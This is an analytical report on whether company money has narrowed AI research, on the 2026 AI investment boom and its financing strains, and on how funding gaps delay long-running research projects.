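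A fall in diversity (*D*) does not by itself mean that researchers have abandoned any topic. Suppose a field has 300 papers spread evenly over three topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. Counting each pair of topics in both directions, *D* is 0.67. If the field grows to 3,000 papers, with 2,400 on one topic and 300 on each of the others, *D* falls to 0.34, although every topic has at least three times as many papers as before.

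In Klinger and colleagues' data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising from 2017. Diversity may have begun to fall by 2020, depending on the measure. The pattern mostly held when they used another topic algorithm, a different definition of AI or the same number of papers from each year. These results are good evidence that the field stopped broadening, but weaker evidence that it narrowed.

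More recent studies point to narrowing. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and measured how unequally attention was spread across all these words, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all words are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Part of the rise may reflect AI's growing share of computer science, which went from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

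Word counts can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become much more alike after 2022. Much of that similarity came from standard phrases rather than topics, and it shrank substantially when the researchers removed 105 of those phrases. Such phrases could also have added to the later part of the rise in computer science, but they are less likely to explain why the rise began in 2017, before researchers had chatbots to help them write.

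*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examines five conferences from 2017 to 2025 in more detail. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, papers on large language models rose from very few before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on many older, more specialised tasks stopped growing, unlike in the example above. Meanwhile, many new topics appeared within language model research, such as models that look up documents before answering. Whether the field narrowed therefore depends partly on whether one counts the variety within that research.

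### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers published after 2015 that involved companies with papers that didn't. They drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so that the larger group would not look more diverse just because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies published relatively more on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising, and getting more out of GPUs. Other institutions published relatively more on medical scans, pandemics, law, ethics, and methods outside deep learning.

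The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues studied 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, and tested whether companies' AI research was less diverse than that of other organisations with a similar number of papers. Fifteen of their 18 estimates showed lower diversity in companies, but only five were statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of those five came from models with a separate term for every organisation. These models can't cleanly separate the effect of being a company from an organisation's other characteristics, because organisations rarely change from a university into a company. The other two came from the nine simpler models.

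Some universities also looked more like companies than like other universities. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with Google and Microsoft, had some of the least diverse research for their size. These four universities are also among those that work most with companies. Company partnerships may have narrowed their research, or companies may have chosen partners who already worked on deep learning. Klinger and colleagues say their descriptive analysis can't show cause and effect.

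### What citations can show

Even if companies publish only a small share of papers, they could still set the field's direction by writing the ones that others build on. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers involving a company averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the rest. Company papers still received about twice as many citations after accounting for topic, year and the number of institutions involved.

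Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar gap at conferences. Their data end in 2022, so they describe the field before the current boom.

| Papers from 2018–2022 | Company-funded | Other funding | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

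The study's headline figures make the gap look larger. Gnewuch and Ruas state that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each, and it usually rises more slowly than the number of papers. For example, a group of 100 papers might have an index of 30, or 30%. Adding another 100 papers with identical citation counts might raise the index to 40, or 20% of the total. The calculation therefore favours the smallest group, the company-funded one. The medians avoid this problem and still show a large gap.

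Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular, because it cites other company-funded papers more than the rest of the field does, by 2 percentage points. By the same measure, papers with other funding and papers with none favoured their own groups even more. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports the opposite, with industry favouring its own papers more than academia does. Sorting papers by funder and by the authors' employer evidently gives different answers, so the case for insularity is weak. The bias towards recent work is real but small, with a difference of three months between company-funded papers and those with no named funder.

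*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) concludes that industry teams' work is more prominent, while academic teams seem to produce the most novel research. Companies' high citation counts therefore don't mean that they do the most original work. The study recommends that academics keep doing novel research, which complements industry's work. If they abandon it to follow prominent work, the field loses some of its novel research.

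### Safety research

Some researchers think companies have directed work on AI safety towards problems that are convenient for them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model classified 1,178 of the papers as about safety and reliability.

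Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly concentrate on pre-release work, especially testing models and training them to behave as intended. They argue that companies neglect the harms that appear once people use the models. Ethics and bias featured far more prominently in the universities' work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, so the companies' priorities could easily become the field's.

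But companies and universities differ only slightly in how often they study high-risk topics related to real use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for eight such topics and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows their counts as papers per thousand, with credit for joint papers divided among the authors' institutions.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
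|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. On the other six topics combined, companies published about 35 papers per thousand and universities 32. Companies published twice as much on accuracy, presumably because customers complain about invented facts. Safety papers also made up a larger share of company output (16%) than of university output (12%).

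These numbers fit the claim that companies prefer safety topics that help their products, but not the claim that only companies neglect harm to users, because universities hardly studied it either. One likely reason is that companies hold the records of what people ask a model and what it answers, and outsiders see little of them. Company control of data could hold back research on deployment even if companies funded no academics. Strauss and colleagues also think that concern about catastrophic risks from future AI, which has little to do with profit, drew researchers towards studying the model itself.

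Published papers may also differ from what companies study in private. Google opposed the publication of a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, but it was published anyway. Two of Google's ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in the dispute. It is hard to know how often such disputes end with no paper.

### When private profit and public benefit differ

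Economists who study directed technical change examine what determines the direction of innovation as well as its speed, including why markets might develop the wrong technologies even when they spend enough on research. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), summarised in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Daron Acemoglu argues that innovation can move away from what would be best for society if some inventions earn higher profit margins than others, or cause harm that their makers don't pay for. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply this to AI, and argue that companies favour replacing workers over helping them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes their alternative as "machine usefulness", meaning AI that complements what people do.

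Private returns distort the direction of research only when companies capture a larger share of the benefits from some projects than from others. Companies can charge for better advertising, for example, but can charge almost nothing for a study showing that a rival's model is biased. If they captured a tenth of the benefits of every project, they would do too little research but would still rank the projects correctly.

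Competition for credit can narrow research even without companies. Suppose ten teams each choose between a popular method and an alternative, and each team has a 20% chance of success. Society gains 100 if at least one team succeeds with the popular method and 50 if at least one succeeds with the alternative. Teams that succeed with the same method share the credit, and each team chooses the method it expects to earn it the most credit.

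| Situation | Teams on popular method | Teams on alternative | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 7 | 3 | 103 |
| Teams choose for themselves | 9 | 1 | 97 |
| Companies add 20% to rewards for the popular method | 10 | 0 | 89 |
| A public funder adds 50% to rewards for the alternative | 7 | 3 | 103 |

When eight teams already work on a popular method, a ninth adds little to the chance of success but takes a share of the credit from the others. This incentive already draws too many teams to popular methods, and company money makes the crowding worse. A public subsidy of the right size for alternatives would solve the problem, but in practice a public funder would not know the right size, or even which alternative deserved the money.

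Klinger and colleagues cite formal models with similar results. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that competition sends too many researchers into areas that look profitable. Bryan and Lemus find that when discoveries build on one another, companies race towards those that pay off soonest. Acemoglu showed in 2011 that researchers have too little reason to keep developing a second-best technology in case the leading one fails.

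The evidence for AI supports only part of this argument. Companies do specialise in commercially useful topics, which could be a sensible division of labour if universities did the rest. In drug research, for instance, universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost while companies run the clinical trials. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the *Science* article, argues that AI research is harder to divide this way, because improving a system like ChatGPT means working on the whole model, which universities don't own and can't afford to train.

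Showing that AI research is going in the wrong direction would also require knowing the social value of the research that nobody did. No study of AI research measures that. Companies also create benefits they don't get paid for, including free software that academics use. Acemoglu's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some distortion, but the evidence isn't enough to determine how large it is.

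### The case that money followed the science

The main counterargument is that AI research would have narrowed even without company money. When a method suddenly works much better than its rivals, researchers switch to it to solve problems, and students switch to learn something useful. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, after cryo-electron microscopy (which images frozen molecules) and after AlphaFold. Among computer scientists who changed subfields, 54% moved into AI. Lu and colleagues' main analysis does not include funding.

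One view is that companies backed deep learning because it worked, and that the correlation between company money and popular topics reflects their good judgement more than their influence. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, which draws on Klinger and colleagues' work, concedes that concentrating on one design may save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. Some of the earlier variety in research may have come from academics who lacked the skills or equipment to use better methods.

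Citation counts measure attention, so they can't show on their own whether company money changes what other researchers study. A researcher may cite a company's paper because it introduced software she used, because she is criticising it, or because its author was already famous before the company hired him. She may also have chosen her topic before she read the paper. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in citations.

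Public funding can narrow research too. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year while its total funding held steady, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. They suspect that universities hire staff in areas where they expect grants, and that academics who need a grant for promotion choose topics that funders like. A university might therefore move towards AI without receiving any company money.

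The reply is a strong objection to treating the correlations as proof that company money steers research, but it explains the timing less well. If every breakthrough narrowed a field, attention should also have narrowed after 2012, when a deep learning system called AlexNet transformed computer vision. In Lu and colleagues' data, it didn't. It began to narrow in 2017, when the transformer appeared and while the share of conference papers with company funding was rising from 4% to 11%. The transformer may have been a bigger breakthrough, or company money may have amplified its effect. The timing can't show which mattered more.

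The efficiency argument also does not show that the field has kept enough variety. Researchers can concentrate on the best current method and still maintain a few alternatives, as an investor does with a portfolio. Investors sometimes fund these alternatives themselves, as they have with the neolabs. The main disagreement is over how likely today's methods are to hit a limit and how long it would take to revive a neglected alternative.

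### An experiment that could tell

Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who begin working with companies to see whether their topics change. That would be better than comparing companies with universities, but researchers who are already changing direction may be more likely to seek company partners. Choosing at random which researchers get company partners would solve this problem.

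A public programme that hands out compute could test whether company cloud credits change what researchers study. For example, the US National AI Research Resource could select 900 good proposals, about as many teams as its pilot supported, and randomly assign 300 to each of three groups. One group would get time on public machines, one would get company cloud credits for the same amount of computing, and one would get cash of equal value to spend on any part of the project. After three years, researchers who didn't know which group a team belonged to would compare its papers with its original proposal. This experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of just under a quarter of a standard deviation.

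If cheap compute draws researchers to certain methods, both compute groups should move further towards large models than the cash group. If the company itself matters, for example through its software, staff or expectations, the group with company credits should move further than the group using public machines. If researchers are only following a breakthrough, all three groups should change similarly.

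The experiment would miss anything that affects the whole field equally, such as widely used benchmarks or the prospect of a well-paid job. Funding cuts unrelated to the research could help there. If a company cut its academic grants because its advertising revenue fell, economists could track what the researchers who lost their grants studied next. If company money had steered them, some should return to their earlier topics, while those who had chosen their topics for scientific reasons should keep them. A contraction in AI investment would probably provide many such cases.

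## How an AI investment boom can turn into a contraction

A contraction in AI investment can begin while AI products are still selling well, if companies spend more cash than they earn and depend on outside funders for the rest. Those funders can change their minds within weeks, but a data center takes years to earn back its cost.

Amazon's accounts show how quickly capital spending can overtake operating cash flow. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Its net purchases of property and equipment rose by 82%, to about $211 billion. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after these purchases, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. If operating cash flow and net purchases each kept growing at their current rates for another year, the outflow would reach about $166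 billion.

A company in this position can spend its savings, borrow or sell new shares, but none of these sources can keep growing forever. Lenders don't want too much of their money in one industry, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the profits. When either group becomes reluctant, financing costs more, and projects that were barely worthwhile no longer are. The company then trims its capital spending, which reduces chipmakers' sales. Their share prices fall, and they have less to invest in labs and startups, which in turn buy less compute.

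By early December 2026, this process was about half complete. Companies were borrowing heavily, lenders had become choosier and some startups were accepting lower valuations, but the largest companies had not cut back on building.

### Third-quarter cash flows

Three of the four big hyperscalers spent more cash than they earned in the third quarter of 2026. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and come from Finance.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying the Financial Times.

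| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | over 50 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 |

The three shortfalls total about $45 billion. A year earlier, the same three companies had a combined $36.4 billion left over. Meta had not had a negative quarter since it went public in 2012.

Amazon's $42.4 billion shortfall is the company's figure for twelve months, though some reports give it as the figure for the quarter. The mistake may come from Amazon's operating cash flow for the quarter, which was also about $42 billion.

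A company can spend more cash than it brings in and still report a profit. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the same quarter, because its accounts spread the cost of data centers over many years. It has also recovered from a cash shortfall before. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) reports an outflow of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022. Amazon then cut its cloud division's capital spending, and its twelve-month free cash flow was positive again by mid-2023. It peaked at $52.9 billion in mid-2024, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026).

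Investors were less forgiving this time, partly because the older businesses that pay for the data centers looked weaker. Google's search business slowed, and Alphabet's managers acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Together, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their results.

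They also raised outside money. Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of hyperscaler bonds by November, more than the $250 billion it had forecast for the whole year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. On 1 December, Amazon said it was seeking another $13 billion through notes that investors can convert into shares.

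### Where lenders set limits

Lenders became cautious partly for reasons unrelated to AI. In October, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and that the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. But borrowing costs rose faster for AI companies than for others. Bank of America calculated that the extra interest hyperscalers pay on ten-year bonds over government debt had risen by about 0.5 percentage points in 2026, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies with no link to AI.

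Some lenders had lent as much to the sector as they wanted to. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer, told Reuters that debt investors' "books have become full" after a year of enthusiasm for anyone building data centers. In mid-October, Mills wrote in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (2026) that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability put the largest American banks' exposure to AI at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total also includes loans to large technology firms and utilities, so much of it would probably survive a bust in AI.

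Banks also started passing risk to others. ING put about $500 million of data center loans up for sale, and Barclays bought insurance on its AI loans. In a typical deal, a bank transfers 20% to 50% of a loan's risk to insurers and pays them 50% to 70% of the income it expected from that part. Few banks would give up so much income unless they were worried about the loans or needed room for new ones. Korea JoongAng Daily mentions both motives, so the deals are not only a sign that banks are pulling back from AI lending.

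The clearest sign of a limit is the fall in US sales of data center securities, which are bundles of debt repaid from data center income. Sales over three months were 19.9% lower than a year earlier. The decline was recent, since sales for the year to early November were still up 1.2%.

### Money that goes in a circle

Suppliers' own money paid for some of the sales that reassured lenders. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, even though it has $3 billion less cash than it started with. It also has a stake in the lab, which may turn out to be worth a great deal or nothing.

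The chipmaker's investment in the lab can be sensible if the lab finds paying customers. It becomes a problem when other investors treat the $10 billion as evidence of demand and lend against it. If the chipmaker stops investing, its sales fall by $10 billion, although no outside customer has bought any less.

Real deals are more complicated, but some follow this pattern. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which all make chips or chip components, joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data center campus for OpenAI, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), an opinion piece by an outside contributor to Fortune. Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, which would probably happen just as Nvidia's own sales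 were falling.

Circular deals can't explain most of Nvidia's sales, however. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), from the German investor site AktienCheck, reports that hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the third quarter. The hyperscalers mostly pay from their own earnings or with borrowed money. Some of the chips serve labs in which they hold stakes, but outsiders can't tell how many.

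### How long a chip lasts

Depreciation makes it harder to tell whether the spending is paying off. If a company buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, as Alphabet does for its servers, its annual profit falls by $16.7 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, its annual profit falls by $33.3 billion, even though the chips and the cash spent are the same.

If the company assumes its chips will last six years and they turn out to be worthless after three, it still has $50 billion of them on its books. It must then write off that amount at once, which accountants call an impairment. The research firm Gartner warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030.

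How long chips stay useful depends on how quickly new ones improve and how scarce computing is. If computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much computing after three years. If chips were plentiful, a three-year-old chip might then rent for little more than a third of its original price. During a shortage, customers will pay well even for old chips, so assuming a long useful life can look justified until demand weakens.

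Depreciation continues after investment stops. A company that bought $100 billion of chips in each of three years, assuming six-year lives, would carry $50 billion of depreciation a year for another three years. Its cash flow would recover immediately, but depreciation would continue to reduce its profits. Managers who set research budgets as a share of profits could therefore keep cutting them long after capital spending contracts.

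### The autumn sell-off

American technology shares peaked in early October 2026. At its lowest in November, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 11% below its record, and Nvidia had lost nearly half its value, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. By 1 December, the index was within 5.3% of its record and Nvidia was about 34% below its own. On 4 December, the index fell another 1.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). The S&P 500 was then about 6.6% below its peak, a decline too small to call a crash.

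The fall had several causes, and some had little to do with AI's prospects. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the November drop to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and Democratic gains in the US midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid questions about national security. He denied compromising it and has since returned. The election worried investors because a Democratic Congress might restrict new data centers.

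Huang's private life has no bearing on whether world models will work. If the crisis at Nvidia kept a startup building them from raising its next round, that accidental change in funding could help economists measure how money affects research. They would have to separate its effect from that of the doubts about AI's returns that surfaced in the same weeks.

### New terms for OpenAI and Anthropic

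OpenAI began talks in late September to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors thought the price was too high. OpenAI lowered its target to $1.25 trillion and cut the round by about a third, to about $20 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Sky News Arabia. The lower target was still 47% above its last announced valuation of $852 billion, so its valuation was still rising, but by less than OpenAI had sought. The $20 billion would cover less than five months of the compute spending OpenAI planned for 2026. The company also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

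Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November. It had first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, but sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic was due about $79.4 billion of this, and the rest was due to existing shareholders. The $26 billion sale to its suppliers was additional. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of the first day at $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others may still receive. Some bankers had hoped for $2 trillion with those shares included. The share price fell below $83 in late November, then rose to $110.76 by 1 December.

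The listing left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The company has committed to spending $900 billion on computing, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*. Its cash would cover more than three years of computing at that rate, even without any revenue. Later years will cost more, but if AI companies could no longer raise money from the market in 2027, Anthropic's research would probably not be interrupted straight away. Anthropic has indicated that it doesn't expect to sell shares again for the foreseeable future.

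Public shareholders could still affect what Anthropic does. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as safety required and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Nobody can judge that promise until the company has a bad quarter. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares, because early shareholders will gradually become free to sell.

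### Is it a bust or a pause?

Strong cloud growth and rising investment plans support the optimists' case. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and the company projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, up from $88.1 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, predicted in August that the five largest hyperscalers would spend a total of about $1.3 trillion. Past warnings have also been wrong. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that for three years investors had treated every sign of weakness as the end of the boom, and had then seen new records.

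Kress and Jassy sell chips and computing, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The bigger problem is that rising spending would require more borrowing. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and run $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24. Goldman Sachs expects them to issue $440 billion of bonds that year. The optimistic case therefore depends on continued lending, and some lenders have already begun to refuse.

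Sceptics doubt that customers will ever pay enough to justify the spending. Gartner calculated that AI data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Counting from 2026, that averages $1.7 trillion a year, about nine times the current annual sales of Amazon's cloud business. Howard Marks, co-chairman of the investment firm Oaktree, said "Who knows?" in a Bloomberg interview about whether profits would be high enough for an attractive return. Jody Jonsson, vice chair of the investment firm Capital Group, said that much of the debt is outside the companies' own accounts, among a handful of firms that do business with one another.

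Cloud growth is good evidence against the sceptics, but it partly depends on the boom, because labs spend some of their investors' money on cloud computing. At Microsoft, frontier model companies accounted for about a tenth of cloud revenue, so most of the demand came from elsewhere. It is harder to know whether those other customers will keep buying when prices reflect the full cost of the data centers. Amazon announced its 2026 spending plan in February, so the next test will come in early 2027, when a lower figure would mean that shareholders and lenders had changed what the company builds.

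### Who runs short first

Startups without revenue are the most exposed because they need new money most often. Howard Morgan of the venture firm B Capital said he was telling some AI startups to accept lower valuations than they had hoped for. Other investors advised founders to raise money quickly and control their spending. But some AI companies with no product were still raising money at huge valuations. Minevich reports that global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, though a few enormous rounds can dominate such totals. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to take more than a third of global startup investment. Experimental startups would probably suffer most in a downturn, since investors move towards safer companies.

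Data center operators that depend on debt are the next most exposed, though in 2026 they were the first to show strain. CoreWeave rents out AI chips that it buys largely with borrowed money. The yield on some of its bonds rose to about 15% in October, according to *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay* in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, and Minevich puts the peak above 16%. A similar company, Nebius, failed to carry out a planned bond sale in September and instead took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. CoreWeave's chief executive told staff that its contracts would more than cover its debts. Huang also defended the company, in which Nvidia owns shares. Bond prices change every day, while startups' valuations change only when they raise money, so bad news can appear first at companies that are not the most exposed.

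Labs are less exposed than data center operators, though some are more exposed than others. Anthropic has raised enough to get through a bad year or two, while OpenAI still needs funding from private investors, lenders or customers until it lists its shares. Both depend on the operators, because a bankrupt operator may not finish a data center that a lab was counting on.

The large, profitable companies can stop building whenever they choose, and their cash flow would recover within a few quarters, as Amazon's did after 2022. But they may cut other spending first. Microsoft was the only one of the four with cash to spare in the third quarter, and it still offered about 60,000 employees voluntary departure to control its budget. A researcher at such a company could lose colleagues so that it can keep funding data centers.

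### What a bust leaves behind

In a bust, investors' money disappears much faster than the infrastructure it paid for. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Many of them failed, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, which both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. But the cables remained, and new owners who had bought them cheaply could offer capacity at low prices to later internet companies.

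A slump would leave less value in AI data centers than in fibre networks, because chips age faster than cables. Microsoft was spending about two thirds of its capital budget on processors in the second quarter of 2026 and expects its data centers to last 25 years. If a company spent $100 billion in those proportions just before a five-year slump, and its chips lasted six years, $11 billion of the chips and $27 billion of the buildings would remain on its books at the end. If it had bought cables with a 25-year life instead, $80 billion would remain. Owners of fibre can also increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end, whereas the owner of an old data center has to buy new chips.

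The other difference, which favours AI, is that much of the fibre was idle when the crash came, while cloud companies in 2026 could still sell almost all the computing they installed. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up", according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. If financing dried up but demand held up, somebody would keep most of the machines running.

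Cheap chips after a bust could help researchers who can't afford them now. A new owner who bought a failed operator's chips at a discount would need to cover little more than power and upkeep, so rental prices could fall sharply. Universities and small startups with some cash would benefit for as long as the chips lasted. Labs with long contracts would still be paying the prices they agreed to during the boom.

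Skills keep their value longer than chips. The boom has trained thousands of engineers and researchers to build and run very large models, and published methods and free software stay available even if companies go bankrupt. But skills last only if people keep using them, and a research group whose members have moved to other employers can't simply restart when funding returns.

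## Why funding gaps stall long-running projects

A funding gap is a period when a continuing project has lost one source of money and not yet gained another. Gaps happen even in good years, because most funders pay for a few years at a time before deciding whether to renew. In a contraction, gaps become more common and last longer because many funders hesitate at once. Long projects are the most exposed because they need the most renewals. If one renewal in five arrives late, which is about the rate for the main American medical research grant, a project that needs five renewals has about a one in three chance of avoiding a gap.

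### What a gap does to a project

Funding gaps harm projects before the money runs out, because a project leader who doesn't know whether the next grant will come stops hiring, and the staff start looking for other jobs. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) includes interviews with six heads of American medical laboratories whose grants had arrived late. One lab head said a union contract obliged the lab to warn staff six months ahead if it had not secured their salaries. Another had lost a technician who found a new job before the delayed money came.

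People who leave a project take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned a method or which settings make a machine work. AI teams also depend on their members' memory of which training runs failed and what they tried next, because this is rarely clear from the code.

The gap next affects equipment and data. A group that rents its computers loses access when it stops paying, and may also lose stored data and half-trained models. Software goes out of date if nobody maintains it. If the project was collecting measurements over time, later funding can't recover the months it missed.

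After a funding gap, a project's leader has to apply for new money with fewer people and older results. One lab head compared this to falling behind a wave, when "you don't have people and can't produce data." The natural response is to propose something the remaining staff can finish quickly.

Fear of a funding gap can lead researchers to choose shorter projects even if the gap never comes. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, a successful application typically takes 8 to 20 months to bring in money. A scientist with a five-year grant who wants to be sure of avoiding a gap must therefore apply 20 months before it ends, with only 40 months of results. A startup that has 18 months of cash and needs six months to raise more has only a year to produce results before it starts fundraising. Neither can easily commit to an experiment that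 will produce no results for four years.

### Why a six-month gap costs more than six months

Suppose a ten-person project loses its funding for six months. Staff start leaving three months before the money stops, and output falls steadily to 80% of normal by that date. During the gap, emergency money keeps two people, who do 20% of the usual work. When funding returns, the project takes six months to rebuild its team, and output rises steadily to 100% over that time. The project also spends a month repeating work because some data and software have lapsed.

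| Period | Length in months | Average output | Months of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start leaving | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| No funding | 6 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Rebuilding the team | 6 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Repeating lapsed work | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 |

The project finishes eight and a half months late. On the same assumptions, a gap of *g* months delays the project by 3.7 + 0.8*g* months, so even a two-month gap delays it by more than five months. The 3.7 months are the time lost when the team leaves and has to be replaced, and they apply however short the gap is, unless the staff stay. A funder who could keep all ten people for the two months would avoid the whole delay.

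The calculation includes only time. The project pays fewer wages while it is short of staff, so the gap hurts its budget less than its schedule. The lost time matters more in some fields than in others. A historian's book may be worth as much a year later, but a new way of training AI models may not be, because other groups will have moved on.

### What happened to labs whose grants came late

The best evidence on gaps comes from the NIH's standard research grant, the R01. It lasts four or five years, and a scientist can then apply to renew it. Sometimes the NIH approves a renewal but pays late, often because Congress has not passed a budget or because the scientist had to revise the application. Economists can use these delays to study the effect of gaps because every project in the comparison eventually got its money.

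*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) compared labs whose renewals came more than 30 days late with labs whose renewals came on time. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in spending at the on-time labs from the change at the delayed labs over the same part of the grant cycle. The sample included 356 renewals at labs with a single R01, of which 72 were late. Over 16 months, spending at the delayed labs was 52% lower than it would otherwise have been, and it took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. The typical delay was about three months, which leaves about six months of rebuilding, so the figure in the example above is plausible.

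Tham, Staudt and colleagues then used tax records to follow the people who worked in such labs. The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Effect of a late renewal | Labs with one R01 | Labs with several |
|---|---|---|
| Spending from NIH grants, at its lowest | 96% lower | stable |
| Employees paid from the lab head's NIH grants, a month after expiry | 87% fewer | 22% fewer |
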